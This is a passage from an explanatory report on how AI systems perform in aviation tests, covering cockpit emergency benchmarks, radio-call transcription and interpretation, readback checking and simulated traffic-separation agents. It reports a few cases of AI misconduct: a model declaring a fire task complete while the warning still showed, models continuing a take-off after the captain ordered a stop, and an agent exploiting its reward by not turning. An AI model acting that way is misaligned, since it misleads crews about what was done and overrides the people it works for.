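and the model would have had a perfect record on about 28 tasks. It had one on 39, so its failures cluster on certain tasks. On the remaining 34 tasks it succeeded in only 42 of 102 runs, or 41%.

Clustered failures are better for a developer than the same number scattered at random, because the developer may be able to identify the difficult procedures and avoid using the model for them. But at least 21 of the 34 tasks must have produced both a success and a failure, because those 42 successes came from tasks on which the model failed at least once, and no such task can account for more than two of them. The other models also had mixed results. Across all models, 30.6% of the 876 combinations of a model and a task produced both successes and failures. The simulated cockpit responds identically to identical actions, so the variation came from the models.

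Three successes in a row are also weak evidence about any one task, since the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 63%. The 39 tasks indicate where the model is strong, but an airline would want many more runs of each procedure before relying on the model.

### Good general reasons and the wrong aircraft

To find out why models failed, the developers read all 451 failed runs from three models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. In some runs, the model had a reason that sounds sensible but contradicts the handbook.

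In an engine fire in the Piper, for example, the handbook procedure includes opening the cowl flaps, small doors that let cooling air flow through the engine compartment. The models repeatedly left this step out, and some closed the flaps to cut off the fire's oxygen. Smothering a fire works for a burning frying pan, so this reasoning would probably convince a reader who knew nothing about the aircraft. But the correct position depends on how the manufacturer designed the engine installation, and general knowledge about fires isn't enough to determine it.

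Another comes from the Piper's procedure for a propeller that is turning too fast. The pilot should close the throttle, move the propeller control to its lowest speed setting, slow the aircraft down, and then use as much throttle as keeps the propeller below 2,700 revolutions per minute. DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out the first two steps, saw a reading of 2,710 and concluded that the governor, which regulates propeller speed, had failed. It then turned the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow and shut the engine down. The diagnosis may well have been right, but the handbook's procedure keeps the engine running, and the shutdown removed half the aircraft's power when the propeller was only ten revolutions per minute over the limit. In another run, the model shut the engine down even though the propeller speed had already returned to normal.

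In these errors, as in the one about the traffic cones, the model applies a general rule that is usually true where a more specific rule should override it. In the cockpit tasks, though, the models had no handbook to consult, so they had to recall the specific rule from training. A pilot new to the Piper and without its handbook might also close the cowl flaps.

That excuse doesn't cover every failure. In one run, the model responded to an electrical fire in the Cessna by turning off the main power and the other electrical loads, closing the vents and using the extinguisher, but it did not turn off the standby battery, a backup supply for essential instruments. The fire warning stayed on. The model then checked the standby battery, found it still armed, and left it armed. It opened the vents, switched the main power back on, read the warning again, and declared the task complete although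 the warning still showed an electrical fire. It takes only common sense to know that a fire is still burning and that this is a bad time to restore power. The model had read the warning, but this didn't change what it did next.

Another task was a rejected take-off in the Piper. In some failed runs, models continued the take-off procedure even though the captain had told them to stop.

### Exam scores and cockpit scores

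AeroCopilotBench also tested six of the models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions drawn from FAA manuals, regulations and the same two handbooks.

| Model | Written questions answered correctly | Cockpit success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.2% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.3% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.9% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 82.5% | 12.3% |
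| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.4% | 22.4% |

Some of the difference between the two columns comes from the format of the tests rather than from a gap between knowing and doing. A guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, while a cockpit run requires a series of correct steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will complete all ten in only about 60% of runs. Lower cockpit scores are therefore to be expected even from a model that applies its knowledge fairly well.

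The change in the models' ranking is better evidence. Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro are less than half a point apart on the written test, yet DeepSeek succeeded in the cockpit about two and a half times as often. MiniMax-M2.5 had clearly the worst exam score but did better in the cockpit than two of the other models. The correlation between exam score and cockpit success is 0.57, which with only six models is compatible with anything from a strong relationship to none. An airline that picked a model by its exam score could therefore end up with one of the worst in an emergency, and the same caution applies to Pre-Flight's ranking.

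### What the cockpit test leaves out

The main limit on these results is that the models had no handbook or checklist. The developers wanted to test what models had learned, and they recommend a separate test for systems that can look procedures up. Pilots typically memorise the first few actions for an emergency and read the rest from a checklist, because people forget items under pressure. Two thirds of the failures in AeroCopilotBench were runs that achieved the critical goals but left something undone, so a checklist might prevent a large share of them. It would presumably also help with the cowl flaps, but it might help less when a model reads a fire warning and carries on.

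Real cockpit assistants are likely to have access to reference documents. LeRAAT searches manuals, as does the assistant described in FlightGlobal's *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI*. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that built another aviation benchmark with the FAA, plans tasks in which models must look up flap and thrust settings in an aircraft's manual. In one simulator trial, an AI adviser gave pilots wrong advice on this sort of detail.

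The models didn't fly the aircraft either. The developers left that out because LLMs respond too slowly for continuous control and predict fast manoeuvres poorly. More surprisingly for a test of emergencies, there was no time pressure. A model could use up to 48 rounds of commands, and the simulated aircraft didn't lose height while the model processed its response. In one scenario an engine fails just after take-off, which would leave a real crew only seconds to react. The instrument readings were also free of noise, and the faults didn't develop unpredictably.

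People also leave out steps, but no pilots took the test, so it is unknown whether a qualified pilot working from memory would score higher or lower than 72.6% under the same strict scoring. Both aircraft are light and have short handbooks, while an airliner has many more systems that can fail in combination.

Every task also has a correct answer in a handbook. This makes the scoring objective, but it means AeroCopilotBench can't test whether a model recognises a situation that no procedure covers. A model that departed from the handbook for a good reason would fail just like one that wrongly closed the cowl flaps. The benchmark is a demanding test of whether a model notices the state of the aircraft and follows the right procedure to the end. That is a large part of what a crew needs from an adviser, but recognising when no procedure applies is harder.

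Claude Fable 5.1 soon overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been the strongest public model. On 2 September 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis on which it scored five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a newer model won't necessarily do better in the simulated cockpit. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 45.7% of its runs, a rate about seven percentage points below that of its predecessor, GLM-5.1.

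## Tests of understanding and answering radio calls

Much of the context in a flight arrives by voice, in short phrases over a noisy radio. An AI system that interprets, checks or answers these calls has to recognise the words correctly before it can reason about them. In tests from 2026, models were fairly good at identifying who a call was for and at sounding like controllers. They were much worse at details such as runways and conditions, and they often replied with the wrong instruction.

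### From sound to reply

*ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which software plays the pilots who talk to a trainee controller. Filters first reduce the radio noise, and another program cuts out silences, because speech recognisers sometimes invent words in them. A version of OpenAI's Whisper, further trained on local speech, then transcribes the audio. Simple rules tidy the text, so that "eagle one climb flight level two eight zero" becomes "EAGLE 1 climb FL280" (FL280 is about 28,000 feet). The software uses keywords to narrow down the possible commands, and an LLM extracts the callsign (the aircraft's name on the radio), the command, its values and any conditions. An LLM also writes the pilot's reply. A synthetic voice reads the reply aloud, and the simulated aircraft starts to climb.

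Context can help at every step. A recogniser that can't distinguish "eight five" from "eight nine" can choose the flight that surveillance data shows nearby. But data from transponder signals would have left out the fire trucks at LaGuardia. To interpret the text, the software needs information about who is speaking and what was said before, since "hold short of runway 31" is an instruction from a controller but a readback from a pilot. A good reply requires much more, including the positions of other aircraft, the weather, the state of the runway and what the pilot seems to expect.

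### Transcribing the radio

The usual measure of transcription is the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Word error rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) explains that controllers speak too fast for recognisers trained on ordinary speech, and that transmissions can overlap. It also cites an aviation-tuned version of Whisper that reached a word error rate of 1.19% on ATCOSIM, a collection of clean recordings from simulations. Real radio calls are harder to transcribe. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran another aviation-tuned Whisper on two collections of real transmissions in *ATCCaps*.

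| Speech | Recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean simulated calls | Tuned to aviation | 1.19% |
| Real radio, first collection | Tuned to aviation | 14.85% |
| Real radio, second collection | Tuned to aviation | 20.02% |
| Singapore-accented aviation speech | Off the shelf, worst result | 107.80% |
| Singapore-accented aviation speech | Adapted for ASTRA | 23.45% |

Adaptation helps a great deal, but an error rate of 15% is still high for this purpose. If each word independently had a 15% chance of error, a ten-word call would be entirely correct only about 20% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the actual share is probably higher. Li, Song and colleagues found that the remaining errors often involve long callsigns and place names, which are among the words that matter most. In a separate test, they had software decide whether a recording matched a given callsign. It was right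 up to 89% of the time on the first collection and up to 77% on the second.

### Working out what a call means

Models can misread an instruction even when the transcript is perfect. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 LLMs on 1,000 ground-control transmissions from Singapore's Changi Airport, about 1.2 hours of busy traffic from March 2025. For each transmission, the model had to name the action, such as hold, taxi or give way, and pick out the details that action depends on.

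Five tower controllers from Beijing rated how much it would matter if a listener missed or misunderstood each kind of detail. Their average ratings became weights. A callsign has a weight of 1.00, a runway or a condition 0.95, a taxiway 0.90, another vehicle 0.65, a radio frequency 0.30 and a greeting 0.05. The score for a transmission is

score = r × (weight of the required details that the model got right) / (weight of all the required details)

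The factor r is 1 if the model named the correct action. Otherwise, r depends on the risk of the correct action. It is 0 for high-risk actions such as holding or giving way, 0.4 for medium-risk actions such as contacting another controller, and 0.8 for low-risk actions such as a greeting.

Suppose a controller tells an aircraft to give way to a tug, and the model gets the action and the callsign right but names the wrong vehicle. The score is

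1.00 / (1.00 + 0.65) ≈ 0.61

There is also a strict score, which is zero if the model gets the action or any required detail wrong. The strict score seems more accurate in this example, because a crew that gives way to the wrong vehicle may taxi into the path of the one it should have given way to.

Gemini 3 Flash (a preview version) had the best average weighted score, 0.69, just ahead of GPT-5.1 with 0.68. GPT-5.1 had the best strict score, 0.42, meaning it got 42% of the transmissions completely right. Gemini 3 Flash got only 25% completely right, so its errors must have been spread over more transmissions, with each error lowering its weighted score by less. Eight of the 11 models had weighted scores below 0.53.

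The leading models often scored above 94% at identifying callsigns and frequencies. Models did especially badly on runways, which several identified correctly less than 20% of the time. Runways come up only 68 times in the sample because ground controllers deal mostly with taxiways. The runway percentages are therefore imprecise, but they are too low to be explained by chance.

The test also gave each model only one transmission at a time, without the previous call, a map of the airport or the positions of the aircraft. Controllers too would struggle with some transmissions heard in isolation, but none took the test for comparison.

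Off-the-shelf speech recognition made the results far worse. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had a weighted score of 0.45 and a strict score of 0.16 when it worked from perfect transcripts. With transcripts from four versions of Whisper, the weighted score fell to between 0.04 and 0.07, and with an older recogniser it fell to 0.01. The strict score was 0.00 with all five. With Whisper, the model still recognised the type of action about as well as before, so it could often tell that somebody should taxi, but not who or where. This was a weak combination, though, because none of the recognisers had any training on aviation or local speech, and the ASTRA results show how badly such recognisers can do in Singapore. A stronger model with an adapted recogniser would presumably lose much less, but the Changi study didn't test that combination.

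### How much a model can learn from examples

The Changi scoring also counted an answer only if it overlapped almost completely with the text that the annotators had marked, so a model could lose credit for including an extra word. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from August, suggests that such mismatches matter. It tested four models on 500 calls from the United States and Europe. With only a description of the labels, the models extracted an average of 21% of the headings exactly. When the prompt also contained controllers' rules and worked examples, this rose to 77%. Many of the headings missed with the shorter prompt had been in the models' answers, but attached to a neighbouring phrase. Exact extraction of conditions rose less, from 19% to 54%.

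Further training had a similar effect. It raised the share of calls that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, got completely right from 3% to 60%. GPT-5.4 got 44% completely right without examples. The low scores at Changi are therefore a poor guide to what a developer could achieve with effort, but even 60% is far too low for a system that acts on instructions unchecked.

The follow-up replaced the weighted average with a formula in which minor successes can't make up for a serious mistake:

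score = exp[ Σ w × ln(m + 0.00001) / Σ w ]

Here w is the weight of a detail, and m is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not. With the Changi weights, the give-way example would score 0.01 instead of 0.61. Controllers rated how acceptable 200 of the models' answers were. Their ratings correlated more strongly with this score (0.68) than with the weighted average (0.59) or a standard measure that treats all details equally (0.44).

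### Catching wrong readbacks

Checking readbacks is easier in one respect, because the controller's instruction supplies the right answer. The system still has to recognise that "two five zero" and "two fifty" can mean the same thing, while "climb to FL250" and "climb to FL250 after passing RIVER" do not.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* also tested this, with 1,000 readbacks that the researchers constructed. Without examples or further training, six models correctly judged whether a readback was right 71% to 79% of the time. A program that rejected every readback would have scored 70%, because 70% of them contained an error. Three small models reached 93% to 95% after further training, but they still had more trouble with omitted conditions than with wrong numbers or callsigns.

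Models with similar accuracy can also treat serious errors differently. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus were both right a little under 80% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini underestimated the seriousness of the readback in 46% of cases and Qwen-Plus in only 5%. A controller who saw only the urgent warnings would be much worse off with GPT-4o-mini.

A purpose-built monitor can do considerably better than a general model with written instructions. For *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took real exchanges from China and altered correct readbacks to create errors. The task was to sort 1,140 exchanges into five groups: correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard, and not a readback at all. Fixed-rule methods got about 26% right. Qwen3-14B, an LLM given detailed instructions, got 43%, below the 48% that a program would get by labeling every exchange "correct".

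SCOPE adds a small classifier that the researchers trained on similar exchanges. The classifier proposes a label, and the software retrieves examples that resemble the new exchange. The LLM then lists the intention and values in each transmission, compares them and decides whether to change the label. The classifier alone was right 87% of the time, compared with 91% for the whole system. The LLM helped most with incorrect readbacks. In one case, a controller assigned heading 330 and the pilot read back 30. The classifier missed the error, perhaps because the two sentences were so similar, but the LLM detected it.

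In another case, the flight number 7566 appeared in the readback as 75. Deng and colleagues count the resulting alarm as a success, but suggest that speech recognition probably cut the number short. If so, the pilot made no mistake, and the alarm would have been false in real operations.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem in service than in these tests, because most real readbacks are correct. Suppose one readback in 100 is wrong, and a monitor correctly judges 94% of the right ones and 94% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 readbacks it would catch 94 of the 100 errors but also flag 594 correct readbacks, so about six alarms in seven would be false. Controllers might soon stop paying attention to the alarms.

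In the Haneda collision, which Deng and colleagues mention as a reason to automate these checks, the readback matched the instruction. A program that only compares the two transmissions would not have found an error. To catch the misunderstanding, it would have had to track where the aircraft was going.

### Answering in the controller's place

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could reply as controllers throughout a flight. They transcribed the radio exchanges from a Cessna's sightseeing tour of San Francisco Bay into 36 turns, each with a pilot's call and usually a controller's reply. They then gave the pilot's calls one at a time to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six open-weight models. Unlike the agents that choose headings and levels in traffic simulators, these models could not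 see the traffic.

The researchers wrote five prompts, ranging from a bare description of the role to a script with the required reply to many of the pilot's calls. They ran each prompt with and without a transcript of another flight as an example. They also varied the conversation history. With its own history, a model saw its earlier replies, mistakes included, as it would in service. With the true history, software replaced each reply with the real controller's words before the next turn. Three runs of every combination made

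9 models × 5 prompts × 2 × 2 × 3 runs = 540 conversations

Comparing the two histories separates mistakes that arise on a single turn from those caused by earlier mistakes. At turn 24, the pilot confirmed that the aircraft would stay at or below 1,400 feet. The real controller then ended radar service and told the pilot to contact Hayward tower. A model given its own history, in which it had already been repeatedly answering "Roger", said "Roger" again and did not hand the pilot over. With the true history, it gave the right tower and frequency.

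Ghazanfari and colleagues attribute such loops to accumulating errors, and the averages support this explanation. The true history made replies more like the real controller's for all nine models under the most detailed prompt, but it made almost no difference under the simplest prompt. The detailed prompt was also partly to blame, because it told the model to answer "Roger" to a readback containing "at or below 1400", which is what the pilot had just said. The true history seems to have given the model enough evidence of how controllers really talk to depart from that instruction. The prompt's writers had tried to list the right response to each call in advance, and they got this one wrong even though they had the transcript of the flight.

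### Resemblance and correctness

The main automatic measure was ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's reply and the real one. Other words may come in between. If that series has L words,

ROUGE-L = 2L / (words in the model's reply + words in the real reply)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average, 0.31, when given the example flight and the true history. It scored 0.28 with its own history, the only kind available in service. These scores are low, but they aren't percentages of correct replies, because there are usually several acceptable things to say.

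Turn 34 shows how misleading the measure can be. The Cessna was approaching Palo Alto when the pilot asked to make a full-stop landing. The real controller acknowledged the request and described the aircraft to follow. GPT-5.4-mini cleared the Cessna to land, and both a model acting as judge and a human expert gave that reply full marks. Gemma-2-9B told the airborne pilot to "taxi to the run-up via zulu", an instruction that appears word for word in the example flight from another airport. The formula gives the good reply about 0.34 and the dangerous one 0.39, because the dangerous one shares one more word with the real transmission.

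With the example flight, eight of the nine models gave replies closer to the real ones, but the judge's ratings did not clearly change. The models apparently learned from the example how controllers talk, but not what to tell the pilot they were answering.

GPT-5.5 acted as the judge and rated 4,500 replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. On average it gave about 4.1 for callsign use and for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. The researchers had selected the replies most similar to the real controller's, so the average over all replies may well be lower. A human expert who rated 180 of the replies was more lenient, giving 3.8 for correctness where the judge had given 2.9 for the same replies. Both rated correctness lowest and callsign use and brevity highest. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the models sounded better than they were, but much less clear how often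 their replies were unusable.

The human ratings also have problems. They came from only one expert, who could see the judge's scores while rating. At turn 23, Gemma-2-9B reported traffic approaching a runway that nobody had mentioned. The judge seems to have been right to give the reply 1 for avoiding invented facts, whereas the expert gave it 5.

Some replies were impossible to get right from the information provided. When the pilot asked to practise landings at Hayward, the real controller advised against it because there were flocks of birds on both runways. Nothing in the earlier conversation mentioned birds, so even a good model might well have cleared the approach. The pilot's next call was fixed in advance, so it thanked the controller for the bird warning even if the model had not given one. A real pilot could have questioned a strange instruction, which might have corrected some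 of the conversations that went wrong.

This makes the study a better test of how models imitate controllers than of how they would perform with a controller's equipment. Access to radar and weather data would remove one cause of failure, but it might not stop a model from telling an airborne pilot to taxi, since the conversation already made clear that the aircraft was flying.

### Reviewing the conversation after the flight

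Models have done better when they only have to judge whether a completed exchange was dangerous. At airports without control towers, pilots announce their positions and intentions on a shared frequency. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) propose that a model review these calls after the flight, along with weather reports, aircraft tracks and a chart.

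They tried the full combination on one real recording from Half Moon Bay, California. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that one aircraft had turned towards the runway in front of another that had the right of way. This was a fairly easy case because the second pilot had complained on the radio about traffic turning in front and threatened to abandon the landing.

The numerical results come from 94 invented scenarios, and for these the models received only the radio transcript and the weather. Each of six models had to label the scenarios normal or dangerous. The researchers scored them by macro F1. For one label,

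F1 = 2 × correct uses of the label / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed cases)

and macro F1 is the average over both labels. Calling every scenario dangerous would score only about 0.40. All six models exceeded 0.85 with their best prompt, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, did best with 0.96. But the researchers picked the best prompts using the same 94 scenarios, which flatters the results. Mistral-7B scored 0.90 with one prompt and 0.30 with another.

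Models with good scores also made different kinds of mistakes. With its best prompt, GPT-5.4 caught all 63 dangerous scenarios but raised false alarms in 10 of the 31 normal ones. Mistral-7B raised no false alarms but missed nine dangerous scenarios. For a safety office that reviews recordings the next day, GPT-5.4's mistakes are probably preferable, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes of someone's time.

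Noise and poorer transcription reduced the scores of three open-weight models only gradually, in contrast to the collapse at Changi. The recordings used clear synthetic voices, which helped. The task also tolerates more transcription errors than extracting an instruction, which can fail on a single wrong digit. A model can often detect that two aircraft are in conflict without knowing every word, and in some scenarios the pilots say so themselves.

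The task became harder when the models had to distinguish dangers that pilots could still resolve from imminent collisions. The best macro F1 fell to 0.83, and accuracy on some kinds of runway conflict ranged from almost zero to 100%, depending on the model. A system that warned pilots in flight would have to make this distinction before the outcome was known.

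## Simulator examinations of AI agents that separate traffic

A controller's main job is to keep aircraft apart, and researchers have tested AI agents on this task separately from radio communication. The agents in these tests receive traffic data and send instructions directly to a simulator, unlike the models that Ghazanfari and colleagues had speak as controllers. In the most realistic test, two agents kept all aircraft the required distance apart but still failed, because some of their instructions were safe only if nothing went wrong afterwards. All of this work is research, and even the FAA's SMART tool, which recommends routes and schedules, leaves separation to human controllers, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

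### Separation that doesn't depend on the next instruction

British trainees learn to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft have neither, controllers call it a loss of separation. Trainees also learn a stricter technique, in which every instruction must leave the aircraft safely apart even if no further instruction follows. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this technique with an example in which BAW123 needs to climb while AEU666 is crossing above it.

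Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that BAW123 is at 25,000 feet and needs to climb to 35,000, AEU666 is level at 30,000, and they will come within 5 miles of each other in four minutes. The controller could clear BAW123 straight to 35,000 feet. At 2,000 feet per minute, it would reach 31,000 feet in three minutes, which is just high enough, with a minute to spare. But if the aircraft is heavy and climbs at only 1,400 feet per minute, it will be only 600 feet above AEU666 after four minutes. The controller would normally notice the slow climb and step in, unless another transmission blocked the call.

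The safer instruction is to climb to 29,000 feet. BAW123 then stays 1,000 feet below AEU666 however fast it climbs, even if the radio fails, and can climb the rest of the way once the two have passed. Alternatively, the controller can turn AEU666 to pass behind BAW123 and then let BAW123 climb.

The direct climb would also work on most days, so a count of losses of separation can't distinguish the two methods. Nobody can list every relevant circumstance, but the safer method partly solves this problem because the controller doesn't have to foresee why a climb might be slow. It doesn't cover everything, since AEU666 could still lose cabin pressure and have to descend.

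### A trainee's examination for software

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers adapted the first course that NATS gives new controllers, a five-month programme that follows the requirements of the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. Instructors grade trainees on safety, controlling, planning, coordination (keeping agreements with neighbouring sectors about where and at what level to hand over aircraft), communication, and human factors such as recovering from mistakes.

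The examination for agents covers only the first four. The agents sent instructions through a software interface, so they never had to speak, listen or check a readback, and a misunderstanding like the one at Haneda could not arise. The researchers also fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, and developers could switch off the wind if an agent couldn't handle it.

The exercises take place in Medway, a fictional sector that NATS designed to resemble real airspace between airports. The researchers recreated it in BluebirdDT, a simulator that can also reproduce London's airspace. Developers could practise on about 30 exercises, but three more, each lasting 30 minutes, stayed hidden until the examination. An instructor watched each run, graded each area on a four-level scale and explained the grades in writing. A certified assessor then read all the reports and judged each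 area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every area.

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues checked the simulator by replaying instructions that human trainees had given in the college's own simulator. In each exercise, at least 92% of the aircraft stayed within 500 feet and 2.5 miles of their original paths, and the researchers examined the rest by hand.

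They also checked whether instructors agree with one another. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they ranked the runs identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. A measure for the whole group, Kendall's W, was 0.64. With seven instructors, this is nearly the same finding in another form:

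average correlation = (7 × 0.64 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 0.58

The instructors agreed with each other much more than chance would predict, and they graded agents as consistently as they graded trainees. But their agreement was only moderate, so a different instructor might well have graded a particular run differently. Faults that recur across runs and are supported by written reasons are better evidence than any single grade.

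### Clean records and failing grades

The examination tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon represents each flight as a series of points and levels, which it adjusts repeatedly in search of safe and efficient plans. Neither agent is an LLM or learned its behaviour from data, so their grades are not evidence about LLMs.

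| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

In the comments, the assessor mentions no loss of separation by either agent, but Falcon repeatedly left aircraft without assured separation. Hawk gave one unsafe clearance, which it apparently corrected with turns, and failed to ensure separation six times. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues don't specify which of Hawk's two rounds these comments describe, but Hawk failed on safety in both.

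These standards are strict, since a single safety error can severely reduce a grade, but they are meant for beginners, who need much more training before they can control real traffic. Both agents failed because they didn't allow for what might happen next, even though they had accurate data on every aircraft.

Hawk's other grades show that expert criticism can improve a rule-based system. In January, three aircraft missed their agreed exit levels, one by enough to affect two other sectors, and the assessor wrote that Hawk's plans didn't always account for the wider situation. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the right level. If the August assessment reused the three January exercises, though, the developers had already read detailed reports on them, and some of the improvement may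 not carry over to new traffic.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, another Bluebird agent, which checks that each plan is safe by simulating it before issuing any instruction. The simulations include different winds, slow pilot responses, and a case in which the aircraft continue for 15 minutes without further instructions. If any pair gets too close, Mallard looks for another plan. This check assures separation by computation, but it covers only the uncertainties that the designers put into the simulation. Mallard also depends on aircraft following fixed, parallel GPS-guided lanes. So far it has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and it has not taken the examination.

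### Language models as controllers

An early study, *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (Andriuškevičius and Sun, 2024), gave LLMs a simpler version of the task, and the best of them did very well. In each of its 120 scenarios, two to four aircraft would collide unless the agent acted. It could list the aircraft, request details of predicted conflicts, send an instruction, watch what happened, and search a library of notes on earlier conflicts.

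Working alone and without the notes, GPT-4o resolved 112 of the 120 conflicts and Llama 3 70B resolved 62. With the notes, GPT-4o resolved 119 and Llama resolved 91. Llama resolved 115 when three copies divided the work into planning, sending instructions and checking the result.

The figure of 119 may overstate the agent's ability. The library held 110 notes out of a possible 120, which suggests that they came from the same 120 scenarios used in the test. If so, the agent could look up a solution to the conflict it was facing, and 112 is the fairer result. The scoring also recorded only whether the agent resolved the conflict, not whether the solution would still have worked if an aircraft had climbed slowly or a call had been missed.

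Some errors were elementary. Llama planned to put two aircraft at 15,500 and 16,000 feet, and wrote that this 500-foot gap was more than the required 2,000. It also sometimes reused the solution to a similar past conflict even when this created a new conflict, despite an instruction to use its own judgement. In another case, the copy of the model that checked results acted before an earlier instruction had taken full effect, and sent two aircraft climbing towards each other.

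Andriuškevičius and Sun then improved the prompts and reran the failures. GPT-4o, working alone, resolved every case it had failed, while the three-copy version of Llama without the notes still failed four of its five. Because they reran only the failures, it is unknown whether the new prompts would have caused failures in cases the models had resolved earlier. Both models date from 2024, so these errors are weak evidence of what a model from late 2026 would do.

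### Training a model to keep drones apart

Developers can also train an LLM on the task itself. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (March 2026) did this with Qwen-Math-7B, a small model. They simulated delivery drones above Frisco, Texas, where each drone followed a route and could only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. They trained one version of the model on about 38,000 traffic situations, each labeled with the right action. Another version generated several answers to each situation and learned from the scores those answers received.

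The researchers then ran three new traffic layouts ten times each. The model controlled ten drones, and a program with fixed rules controlled the others.

| Layout | Training | Near-collisions per run | Model's drones that avoided one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 3.5 | 12% |
| A | Examples | 1.0 | 77% |
| A | Scores | 1.7 | 57% |
| B | None | 3.4 | 20% |
| B | Examples | 1.9 | 62% |
| B | Scores | 3.0 | 27% |
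| C | None | 4.0 | 5% |
| C | Examples | 1.9 | 52% |
| C | Scores | 2.3 | 42% |

Training on examples helped in every layout, but even in the best case nearly a quarter of the model's drones had a near-collision. The "right" actions in the examples came from fixed rules that considered only the two nearest drones ahead. Sharifi and colleagues leave a comparison with rule-based methods to future work. Without it, it is unclear whether the near-collisions came from flaws in the rules or from the model's failure to copy them, and whether an operator would do better to use the rules directly.

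Slow response is another difficulty. The untrained model needed about 0.2 seconds to produce a short answer for one drone, and the time grew in proportion to the number of drones. Ten drones would take about two seconds, during which the fastest could travel 90 metres, so the model has little time to write out its reasoning.

### Learning from rewards

Most learned agents for this task are networks much smaller than LLMs, trained by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions in a simulator, which returns a numerical reward after each step. Software then adjusts the network so actions leading to higher total rewards become more likely.

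Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained an agent to guide two aircraft through an invented sector. Every six seconds it received ten numbers, such as the distance between the aircraft and how far each was from its route. It could turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It lost reward for leaving the route, for giving instructions too often, and for putting the aircraft on converging paths. When the aircraft are less than 150 miles apart, the last of these terms is

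safety reward = −(1 − d/150) × e^(−(m/5)²)

Here d is the current distance between the aircraft, and m is the closest they will get if they continue as they are, both in nautical miles. When the aircraft are 75 miles apart, the reward is −0.5 if they are heading for a collision, −0.18 if they will pass 5 miles apart, and about −0.01 if they will pass 10 miles apart. The reward therefore encourages the agent to act long before separation is lost, which is closer to the technique trainees learn. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues criticise an otherwise realistic earlier study for penalising only actual losses of separation, because this allows plans that a real controller would consider extremely unsafe.

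After about six years of simulated practice, the agent lost separation in one of 100 test runs. A version that could choose turns of up to 90 degrees lost separation in nine. The better agent still issued an average of 81 instructions per half-hour run, almost three a minute for two aircraft, a rate per aircraft that a controller with a full sector could not keep up.

Rewards can also produce behavior that designers did not intend. In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, Xue, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that often flew straight on when no single turn would prevent another aircraft from coming too close. The agent would lose reward for the intrusion either way, and turning reduced its reward further. The researchers had to add a small credit for turns that increased the distance. Writing a reward is easier than writing a rule for every situation,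 but the designer still has to anticipate how the agent will respond to it.

### What the simulators leave out

These experiments simplify the task by removing much of its context. The drones and many other simulated aircraft keep to set routes, and the agent can change only their speed. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues kept both aircraft at 30,000 feet when testing whether the agent could keep them apart. The ten numbers they used do not cover wind or storms. Simulated aircraft also carry out their instructions, whereas a real pilot may mishear one, refuse it or ask to go around a thunderstorm.

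Each simplification is reasonable for an early experiment, but together they mean that the researchers have already chosen which facts matter, much as they would when setting a written test.

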